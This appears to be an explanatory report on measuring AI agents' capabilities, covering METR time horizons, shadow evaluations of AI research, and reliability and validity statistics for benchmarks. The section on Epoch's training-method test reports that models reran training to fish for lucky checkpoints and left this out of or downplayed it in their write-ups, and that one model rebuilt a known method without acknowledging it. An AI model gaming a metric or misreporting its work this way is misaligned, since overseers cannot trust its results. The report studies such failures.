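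Faulty tasks, like errors in an answer key, matter most near the top of the scale. Import AI describes SWE-bench as effectively saturated at 93.9% for this reason, and notes that about 6% of the labels in the validation set of ImageNet, a well-known image collection, are wrong or ambiguous. If 6% of the tasks in a code-repair benchmark had tests that rejected correct code, a model couldn't score above 94% through skill alone. A higher score would suggest that it had guessed or memorised what the faulty tests accept.

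Even specialist evaluators need to correct many of their tasks. When METR (2026) revised its own suite in January, it removed 15 of the 170 tasks (9%) and updated another 53 (31%). Of those 53, it changed the definition of 40 and the estimated human completion time of 26, including 13 where it changed both. An updated task wasn't necessarily broken, so the 40% of tasks removed or updated isn't a fault rate. But METR had already published results from the old suite before revising it, and evaluators with less time to inspect their tasks probably leave more faults in them.

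### The time horizon

The share of tasks an agent solves is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks are. METR measured difficulty by how long the tasks take humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the human working time of tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR first measures how long people take to complete tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours.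 When METR has no reliable timings for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

METR then chooses and adjusts the scaffold on a small set of tasks and runs the agent on a separate, larger set, so that the adjustments can't inflate the results. The agent attempts each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. Language models and keyword searches flag runs that may involve cheating, METR's staff look for more by hand, and several people review the flagged runs. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

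Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. It can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *t* / *h* is 1 and the chance of success is half. With a horizon of two hours and *b* = 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. The curve uses the logarithm of task length so that going from 30 minutes to two hours counts as the same step as going from two hours to eight, since both multiply the length by four.

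In this example, the same curve gives an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. A shop owner would care more about that figure, or about a 99% horizon. But METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with that horizon also has different chances of success on different two-hour tasks, rather than a 50% chance on each. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

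The people METR timed were also new to the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours for a new hire or freelancer than for someone who knows the code. The shop's regular bookkeeper might close the month in a morning, while an equally skilled newcomer might spend two days working out which supplier is which. METR's tasks are also mostly about software and have clear success criteria. Its researchers found that agents did worse on messier tasks, so a horizon measured on METR's tasks may not apply to accounting.

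### Why the longest tasks are the weak point

The latest figure is a horizon of about one working week. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no margin of error.

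That margin is probably wide, judging by earlier figures. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the specific number literally.

One reason for the uncertainty is that the suite had few long tasks. The January revision raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, out of 228. For Claude Opus 4.5, this lowered the upper end of the interval from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate (METR, 2026). But no task took longer than 30 hours, as METR (2026) notes in a review of its modelling assumptions. The 66-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is therefore more than twice as long as any task the model had attempted.

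Strong models also fail too rarely for the suite to measure them well. Finding the 50% point on the curve requires both tasks the model usually solves and tasks it usually doesn't. Once a model solves much of the suite, a few long tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it began warning on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its suite at the time.

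The third weakness is that the human times for long tasks are more often estimated than measured. Measuring them is expensive because three people attempting a 40-hour task would take 120 hours of skilled work, and some of them may fail. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in these times, which METR's original analysis treats as exact. This widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because leaving out the people who fail makes a hard task look quicker than it is. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

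The rate of growth changed much less, with the doubling time moving by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes every task look 30% too short shifts all the horizons together and leaves the time between doublings unchanged. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the trend, but couldn't test this without more data.

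*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports that the same proportional gain in time horizon can be harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. Fithian used results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and let the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI bend, whereas METR assumes a straight line. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of two to 30 minutes, the relationship was close to METR's straight line.

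How well horizons predict real work is more sharply disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is strong evidence against using the extrapolations to forecast what AI can do in messy workplaces, but weaker evidence against the measurements themselves, because METR already warns that horizons across all economically valuable tasks probably differ by several orders of magnitude.

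### Projects with no known answer

METR's tasks can take days, but each still has an end state that a checker can detect. An *open-ended project* has no fixed end and no known answer for a checker to compare against. A small example is finding out why a bicycle shop's profits fell last year. The agent has to decide whether to look at prices, rent or theft, what evidence would answer the question, and when it has looked hard enough.

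Most evaluations of open-ended work use AI research, partly because many forecasts of very rapid AI progress assume that AI will take over AI research itself. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two existing approaches and their weaknesses. One gives an agent a fixed measure to improve, such as the speed of a training run. This approach is objective and cheap to repeat, but it doesn't test whether the agent can choose what to study or recognise that an idea has failed.

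The other submits papers written by AI to a scientific conference, where the reviewers don't know who wrote them. Such reviews are noisy. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also generate many papers, submit them all and report only the acceptances.

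Kirgis and colleagues propose a third approach, the *shadow evaluation*. They take the main question of a good research paper that isn't yet public and give it to an agent. The paper's authors then grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

They tried this with two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. The first, *Personas*, is about the characters that language models adopt and how to control them. The second, *TabPFN*, looks for a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is being given a different kind of data than before. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for GPU experiments, its own computer and full web access. Its goal was to produce a paper good enough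 for a leading AI conference.

| Criterion | *Personas* | *TabPFN* |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for logistics, such as patching a bug in the scaffold, and to ask for a clearer rewrite at the end. The research team had surveyed 12 collaborators beforehand, and nine of the 11 who answered the relevant question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

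The agents' main weakness was research judgement. They began with ideas much like the authors' own, then dropped them after experiments too small to show whether the ideas worked. The *Personas* agent planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its method after five. On *TabPFN*, the agent tested a few signals, found that none worked and concluded that no useful signal existed. Neither agent spent half of its model budget, though both could see how much was left. Both agents' papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

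The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the criticisms that the human graders later made. Over 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims when they should have reconsidered the research. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good. These results therefore don't show that AI can already judge research better than it can do it.

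### Rediscovering a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that falls between a fixed target and a fully open question. The agent has to invent a new way of training language models. It can choose any approach, but its result is measured numerically. Epoch compares the improvement from the agent's method with the improvement from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method from human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

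Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol hadn't seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access, and each started from a strong existing method. An agent's score is the share it achieved of SDPO's gain over that method. For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent that reached 51.5 would have achieved 15% of the gain.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15%, and Fable 5 didn't improve on the existing method at all. A generous assessment would give Sol 35%, but Sol's method slowed training down. The 15% comes from comparing methods after similar amounts of training time and leaving out gains that Epoch ruled outside the scope of the task. So even though the test has a numerical target, Sol's result can more than double depending on what a person decides to count.

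Epoch's staff also had to check whether the reported gains were real. Both models reran almost identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above average. In its notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that scored well by chance. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A program that recorded only the best score would have counted both models' results as progress.

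Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so the test became whether they could carry out a known idea. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, so in this case the models struggled with more than coming up with the idea. These later runs also show that such a test expires quickly, because the human method stays secret only until developers train the next models.

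### The case for testing so few projects

Two papers are a very small sample. Before the shadow evaluations, the 12 collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that was right for each paper and the results were independent, there was a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) that both would fall short, so two failures alone are very weak evidence against the forecast. The reviews are stronger evidence, because the scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 were well below a weak acceptance and the reviewers gave detailed reasons.

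*ResearchGym* (2026), an earlier set of research tasks, gives another reason to be cautious about single runs. Agents were unreliable overall, but in one run an agent beat the solution from a paper that a leading 2025 conference had highlighted. An evaluator who saw only that run would have greatly overrated the agent. *ResearchGym* also reports impatience, poor use of time and overconfidence in weak hypotheses, much as the shadow evaluations did, so the kinds of failure seem to be more stable than the outcome of any one attempt.

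More projects would help, but a hundred shadow evaluations at $3,000 each would cost $300,000 in model budget and require a hundred unpublished papers whose authors were willing to spend days on a review. The same money could pay for a great many short agent tasks.

The grading is also open to dispute. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have favoured their own approach because they had already answered the questions themselves. Both graders are also co-authors of the study, and a member of its core team helped write the original *TabPFN* paper. Even the collaborators disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or had become stuck on an early idea.

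Kirgis and colleagues accept most of these limitations but reply that they come with the method's strengths. A grader can't know a question deeply without having worked on it. The team published the reviews, and the logs for the paper that is now public, so that other experts can judge the work. They also reran one question with GPT-5.6 Sol on a different scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that a poor setup caused them. Grader bias is a modest worry here because the papers were so weak, but it would be a serious one if an agent wrote a paper that was nearly good enough.

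They also argue that reading a few long runs closely explains failures that a score would hide. A benchmark would have recorded two zeros, but researchers can see from the logs where each project went wrong. In the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two members of the team write that they had wanted to test this ability for two years but waited until they had a method they trusted. They regard shadow evaluations as an addition to automatic tests and blind review.

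METR has moved in the same direction. Its November update includes tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But METR found that the length of the tasks models could handle was still growing exponentially when the results could be checked.

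Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on which kind of work matters more. If developers can improve AI mainly by optimizing well-defined metrics, agents could speed up progress considerably while still failing every shadow evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development works this way.

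## Reliability: how stable the scores are

The two shadow evaluations might have gone differently with other papers, other reviewers or a second attempt by the same agents. Every capability score could vary in this way to some degree, and its reliability is how stable it is across such changes.

Test theory treats each observed score as a true score plus an error. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, define reliability as the true scores' share of the total variance (variance is the average squared distance from the mean):

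reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

The "true" score is only the average over many repetitions, so it can still be wrong. For example, a grader who gives every set of accounts ten points too many is perfectly reliable, but the average is also ten points too high.

Reliability also gives a margin of error for a single score. The standard error of measurement is the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − reliability). If models' scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 5 points and the reliability is 0.90, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so each score is uncertain by about 3 points (two standard errors) either way.

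### Where the error comes from

Suppose an AI scores 70% on a test of written bookkeeping answers. That score could change for at least four reasons:

- **Items.** Another 50 questions might happen to suit the model better.
- **Graders.** Another accountant might be stricter, or care more about different things.
- **Runs.** Models choose their words partly at random, so a second attempt can produce a different answer. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for analysing evaluations, notes that a model tested twice can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two models.
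- **Prompt wording.** The model, or a model grader, may respond differently to instructions that mean the same thing.

Each source of error needs its own remedy. As Truong and Koyejo point out, adding questions won't help if the problem is that graders disagree.

### Measuring an inconsistent model reliably

People also call a model reliable when it gets the same task right every time, whereas the reliability of a score describes the measurement. A model that answers a question correctly on half its attempts is inconsistent, but an evaluator who runs it 1,000 times can still measure its 50% success rate precisely.

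*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions, in 136 families of four close variants each. Eighteen models answered every question six times.

They used two measures. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right, and *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* are right. Suppose a model gets *c* of *n* attempts right, and let C(*a*, *k*) be the number of ways to choose *k* things from *a*. Then:

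pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

A model that is right on five of six attempts has a pass@1 of 83%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because any four attempts include a right one. Its pass^4 is 33%, because only five of the 15 ways to choose four attempts leave out the wrong one.

Under the strictest score in the study, a model passes a family of four variants only if it answers each variant correctly four times, for 16 right answers in all. The top five models got 96% to 98% of questions right on one try but averaged only 86% on the strict score. If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 right in only 61% of families. The actual average is higher because a model's errors tend to fall on the same questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts,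 and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, barely varied between runs. It scored 97.8% on one try and 97.5% when it had to answer the same question correctly four times. Its score fell to 92.4% when it also had to solve all four variants. Failing one variant only weakly predicted failing the others, so these errors don't seem to come from a missing ability.

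Consistency scores also have measurement error. The second and third models scored 86.9% and 85.8%, with margins of error of more than 5 points each, so the test doesn't show which is more consistent. The 86% average also doesn't apply to easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of models had answered incorrectly. There is no human baseline for consistency either. People got 90.8% right, but they answered only one question from each family and didn't have to be right 16 times.

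The choice between the two measures depends on how someone will use the model. If the bicycle shop's AI posts invoices without supervision, the owner should look at pass^k. If it drafts several versions of a letter and the owner picks one, pass@k is more relevant.

### Standard errors and what counts as one observation

The *standard error* estimates how much an average score would vary from one sample of items to another. For *n* separate items, it is:

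standard error = √(variance of the item scores / *n*)

When every question is marked right or wrong and a share *p* of *n* questions is right, the standard error of the score is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*). A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so a score of 85% has a margin of about ±7 points on 100 questions and ±2.2 points on 1,000.

This formula assumes that the items are independent, which often isn't true. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong at once. The *clustered standard error* allows for this:

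clustered standard error = (1 / *n*) × √(sum over clusters of (total deviation in the cluster)²)

A cluster's total deviation is the sum of the differences between each of its scores and the overall average. These totals stay small when high and low scores within a cluster cancel out, but when a cluster's scores are all high or all low, the differences add up and the error grows. On DROP, the clustered error was 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary error of 0.44.

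GDPval's comparisons are also grouped by task. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine for each of 220 tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals. If all 1,980 comparisons were independent, the standard error would be √(0.476 × 0.524 / 1,980), or 1.1 percentage points, and the margin of error would be ±2.2 points. But the nine verdicts on a task concern the same assignment and the same professional's work. If they were always identical, there would be only 220 independent observations, and the margin would be ±6.6 points.

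The right margin is probably in between. With *m* verdicts per task and a correlation of *r* between verdicts on the same task, the variance is 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r* times what it would be if the verdicts were independent. A correlation of 0.3 would multiply the variance by 3.4 and give a margin of ±4.1 points. The difference matters because the narrowest interval (45.4% to 49.8%) excludes 50%, while the widest (41.0% to 54.2%) includes it. The widest interval's margin of ±6.6 points is the maximum only if the tasks are independent of one another. It would be too small if, for example, one strict accountant graded every accounting task.

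Evaluators can reduce the error in a comparison by giving both models the same items and analysing the difference on each. If the two scores have standard errors *A* and *B* and their item scores have a correlation of *r*, the paired standard error is √(*A*² + *B*² − 2*rAB*). Suppose both scores have a standard error of 2 points and the item scores correlate at 0.5. The 95% margin of error on the difference is ±5.5 points without pairing and ±3.9 points with it. A 5-point gap therefore exceeds the margin only in the paired analysis, which needs no extra data.

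Collecting more answers to the same questions improves a score's precision less than adding new questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates "prediction noise", which comes from the randomness of a model's answers, from "data noise", which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over more answers reduces only the first. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance of the score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two-thirds. Four answers to each of 100 questions are therefore only as precise as one answer to each of 200, but require twice as many model runs.

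Miller advises against removing the randomness by setting the model's *temperature* to zero, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that setting. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks words. In a true-or-false version of his example, the model would get each question either always right or always wrong with the temperature at zero. A single run would be just as noisy an estimate as before, and repeating the run would no longer improve it.

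### Agreement between graders

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for lucky agreement with the same formula as Scott's π, the measure from the answer-matching study:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would match if each gave grades at random but at their usual rates. GDPval's experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If there are only two verdicts and they are equally likely, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.71 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.42.

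However, the 71% counts a tie against a win as half agreement, so the matching statistic is weighted kappa, which also gives partial credit for near misses. The result is nearly the same. If 12% of verdicts are ties and the rest split evenly, chance agreement is 51% and weighted kappa is 0.41. When graders use the verdicts at the same rates as each other, chance agreement under this scoring is at least 50%, so 71% agreement can't give a weighted kappa above 0.42.

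Graders agree more often by chance when one side nearly always wins. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons. If the rest were all losses, two graders choosing at random at those rates would agree 78% of the time, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.31. The higher agreement that Patwardhan and colleagues saw for weaker models may therefore be partly due to chance.

Raters are less likely to agree by chance when there are many categories. In *Humanity's First Exam*, two models labelled the causes of 1,492 failures and gave the same label 84% of the time. Kappa was 0.81, which implies they would have agreed by chance about 16% of the time.

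Patwardhan and colleagues say that the usual agreement statistics fit GDPval less well because its verdicts have an order. But *Krippendorff's alpha* can handle ordered grades, as well as missing grades and any number of graders:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The evaluator decides how much each kind of disagreement counts. With GDPval's half-point scoring, average disagreement is 0.29, and chance disagreement is 0.50 when wins and losses are equally common. Alpha is then also 0.42, apart from a small correction for sample size.

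For scores on a scale, such as 0 to 100, evaluators often use the *intraclass correlation*. One common version is:

intraclass correlation = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between graders + leftover variance)

The variance between graders reflects differences in how strict they are overall, so an evaluator who only wants to rank the answers can leave it out. The formula gives the reliability of one grader. For the average of *k* graders, the evaluator divides the last two variances by *k*.

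All of these statistics depend on both how much the answers differ and how careful the graders are. Suppose answers are scored from 0 to 1 and the grader's error has a standard deviation of 0.08. If the answers' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.22, reliability is 0.22² / (0.22² + 0.08²), or 0.88. If the same grader marks a group of strong answers whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 0.04, reliability falls to 0.20. The grader is just as accurate as before, but the differences between these answers are too small for the grader to detect reliably.

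High agreement in one study therefore may not carry over to another. The graders in the 24-question study, for example, would look less consistent on a set of answers of nearly equal quality. It is best to report the grading error in points alongside the coefficient.

| Statistic | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | An average over separate items | Too small if items are related |
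| Clustered standard error | Several questions per passage, or several runs or verdicts per task | Rough when there are few clusters |
| Cohen's kappa | Two graders choosing between categories | Hard to compare when one category dominates |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of graders, with gaps in the data or ordered grades | Doesn't separate the sources of error |
| Intraclass correlation | Several graders giving scores on a scale | Falls when the answers are similar |

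### More items, graders or runs?

*Generalizability theory* splits the variance in scores by source, so that an evaluator can see which source to spend money on reducing. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed it for educational tests in 1972. First, several graders score several models' answers to the same items, and the evaluator estimates how much variance each source contributes. The evaluator then uses those estimates to predict the reliability of other designs.

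To rank models with *i* items, *g* graders and *r* gradings by each grader, the formula is:

*G* = *M* / (*M* + *MI*/*i* + *MG*/*g* + *MIG*/(*i* × *g*) + *E*/(*i* × *g* × *r*))

*M* is the variance between models, which is what the evaluator wants to detect. *MI* measures how much the relative difficulty of the items differs between models, and *MG* measures how much graders differ in which models they favour. *MIG* covers grader preferences that appear only on particular items, and *E* is the variation when a grader scores the same answer again. A grader who is equally strict with every model doesn't affect the ranking, so the formula leaves out overall strictness.

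Truong and Koyejo give illustrative values of 1.0 for *M*, 0.4 for *MI*, 0.3 for *MG* and 0.2 for what is left over. If the leftover part is all variation between repeated gradings, the options compare as follows:

| Design | Gradings per model | *G* |
|---|---|---|
| 20 items, 1 grader, graded once | 20 | 0.75 |
| 20 items, 1 grader, graded five times | 100 | 0.76 |
| 100 items, 1 grader, graded once | 100 | 0.77 |
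| 20 items, 3 graders, graded once | 60 | 0.89 |

Adding two graders improves reliability far more here than adding 80 items, because only more graders reduce *MG*. A test with an answer key has no grader terms, so adding items is usually the best way to improve its reliability. If the model answers each item only once, *MI* includes the random variation in its answers. Extra attempts are therefore worthwhile when results vary a lot between runs, as they can in agent tasks, or when the evaluator wants to estimate pass^k.

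The method also works for prompt wording. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses simulated data in which three model graders, each with four wordings of the same rubric, score 120 short written requests five times. For a single grader and wording, alpha across the five repeats was about 0.93, which looks excellent. But *G* was only 0.74 for a claim that should also hold for other graders and wordings. Grading five times with the same grader and wording raised it to 0.78, while four gradings spread over two graders and two wordings raised it to 0.88.

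The evaluator also has to decide how broad a claim to make. If the three graders are the only ones that matter, their disagreements no longer count as error. In Kishore's example, *G* then rises from 0.93 to 0.98 for the full set of graders and wordings. The higher figure applies to this panel's view of the requests and is weaker evidence of what another panel would think. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) takes the broader approach for student essays, treating the writing tasks and the raters as samples from larger sets.

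### What 350,000 model gradings show

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) applied generalizability theory to real benchmarks. Nine model graders scored answers from 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt set-ups) from 0 to 5, three times each. The questions came from three public sets of open-ended requests, including MT-Bench, and a fourth set that Anand had screened for questions that separate systems well.

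With only one grader, adding items can raise *G* no higher than *M* / (*M* + *MG*). On MT-Bench that limit was 0.60, well below the conventional target of 0.80, but the nine graders included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one. With only the six current graders, the limit rose to 0.798 on MT-Bench and was above 0.80 on the other three sets. At 30 questions, reaching the target on MT-Bench would take 25 graders like the original nine, or five like the six current ones. A reliability figure for a model-graded test therefore means little unless the evaluator says which graders it covers.

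Better instructions helped more than extra graders. Anand regraded answers to the same MT-Bench questions with the benchmark's own prompt, which uses a 10-point scale and supplies reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On matched data, the number of graders needed fell from 18 to three. This fits the 24-question study's finding that graders rely heavily on an official answer.

Pairwise comparison did better still. When four graders compared 11 systems with a fixed opponent, the limit for a single grader was 0.986. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Showing every pair in both orders removes most of this advantage from the average. An evaluator who doesn't do this could easily mistake the advantage for progress, since the median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was only 7 points.

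The 0.986 can also give a false sense of precision. Even with both orders and 805 questions, Anand estimates that one grader can reliably detect only differences of about 10 points. Reliability was high because the systems were so far apart, with win rates from 10% to 87%. An evaluator choosing between two similar models should look at the smallest detectable difference:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

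The error variance is everything after *M* in the denominator of *G*. Anand found 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points on the 0–5 scale. With one grader and all 80 of the benchmark's questions, the smallest detectable difference was 0.54 points, and all 17 improvements were smaller than that. Some of them may be real, and Anand's generic rubric was less precise than MT-Bench's own, but a reader has little reason to trust any one of them without more evidence.

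Anand also found a fault that could make graders seem more consistent than they were. At first, 99.8% of the repeated gradings were identical to the originals, because the service that connected to the models had saved the first reply and returned it without having the answer graded again.

### A clear result from moderate agreement

Low agreement about individual answers doesn't always make a comparison unreliable. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI system with 17 practising hearing specialists in consultations with simulated patients. Four other audiologists graded the transcripts without knowing which came from the AI, with two scoring each transcript.

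The intraclass correlation was 0.57 for one grader and 0.73 for the average of two. Such scores are too unreliable to tell which of two similar consultations was better. But the AI scored higher in all 58 cases, by an average of 1.35 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.54).

This is possible because the gap was large and averaging over many cases cancels out much of the random disagreement. The comparison was also paired. The same grader usually scored both consultations for a case, so a strict grader lowered both scores and left the difference about the same.

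Li and colleagues also checked whether one unusual grader had produced the result. All four graders favoured the AI, by between 0.64 and 2.34 points. When the researchers left out each grader in turn, the average gap stayed between 1.10 and 1.60 points.

The direction of the result is therefore much more certain than its size. The AI led by 1.75 points in Chinese consultations and 0.91 in English ones, but the grader with the largest gap scored only Chinese consultations. Without that grader, the Chinese lead falls to about 1.3 points. The study can't show whether the AI did better in Chinese, the human audiologists in the Chinese group did worse, or one grader was unusually harsh on those audiologists.

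## Validity: whether the score supports the claim

In the audiology study, every grader favoured the AI's consultations, but the patients were simulated. More grading of the same transcripts can't show whether the AI would also do better with real patients, which is a question of validity.

Validity is a property of the claim drawn from a test rather than of the test itself. People can judge whether a benchmark is valid only after they state what conclusion they want to draw from it, about which systems, and for use in what setting.

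### Six kinds of evidence

Suppose an AI scores 90% on a 200-question bookkeeping test, and the bicycle shop's owner concludes that it can do the monthly accounts. Test theory has names for the kinds of evidence that would help:

- *Content validity*: the questions cover the whole job, including matching the bank statement and not just prepaid costs.
- *Criterion validity*: systems with higher scores also do better on a trusted outside measure, such as an accountant's check of the accounts they produce.
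- *Predictive validity*: the outside measure comes later, so January's scores predict which systems make fewer mistakes in the shop by June.
- *Convergent validity*: scores rise and fall with scores on other bookkeeping tests.
- *Discriminant validity*: scores follow other bookkeeping tests more closely than they follow, say, a general knowledge quiz.
- *Ecological validity*: the test resembles the real work, with its faded receipts and missing invoices.

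A test can leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure, which psychologists call *construct underrepresentation*. Its scores can also depend on something other than that ability, which is called *construct-irrelevant variance*. For example, a test that requires answers in a rigid computer format may penalise a system whose bookkeeping is fine. Adding questions won't help, because the format affects every question in the same direction. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the formatting skill separately, so that evaluators can tell formatting errors from bookkeeping errors.

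### Kane's four steps

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, treats validity as an argument that leads from a score to its use. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) lists the four steps in his original account: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and implication. The last covers the decision someone makes with the score.

| Step | What the owner has to believe | What typically breaks it | Where it is weakest |
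|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The 90% reflects how good the answers were. | A wrong answer key, a lenient grader, or a checker that an agent can trick | Written answers with a model grader; agent tasks |
| Generalization | The AI would get about 90% on other questions of this kind. | Too few items, or items the model has seen before | Open-ended projects; long agent tasks |
| Extrapolation | An AI that does well on these questions does well on real accounts. | The test leaves out the messy parts of the job. | Questions with an answer key |
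| Decision | The shop should use the AI. | The score ignores what mistakes cost and who would catch them. | Every format that tests the AI alone |

A scoring rule can be objective and still reward the wrong thing. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives an example from ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. A system could make five guesses per picture and would get full marks if one of them matched the label. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" would get full marks. Five sensible guesses about a picture of a dog sitting in a street could count as an error, because each picture had only one official label.

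Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together are sufficient for a score to generalize: the items played no part in building the model, they are a random sample of the kind in question, and there are enough of them. The two shadow evaluations of AI research plainly have too few items. Keyed tests can easily have enough, but contamination often makes them fail the first condition. Random sampling is uncommon in any format. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed chose even some of their items at random.

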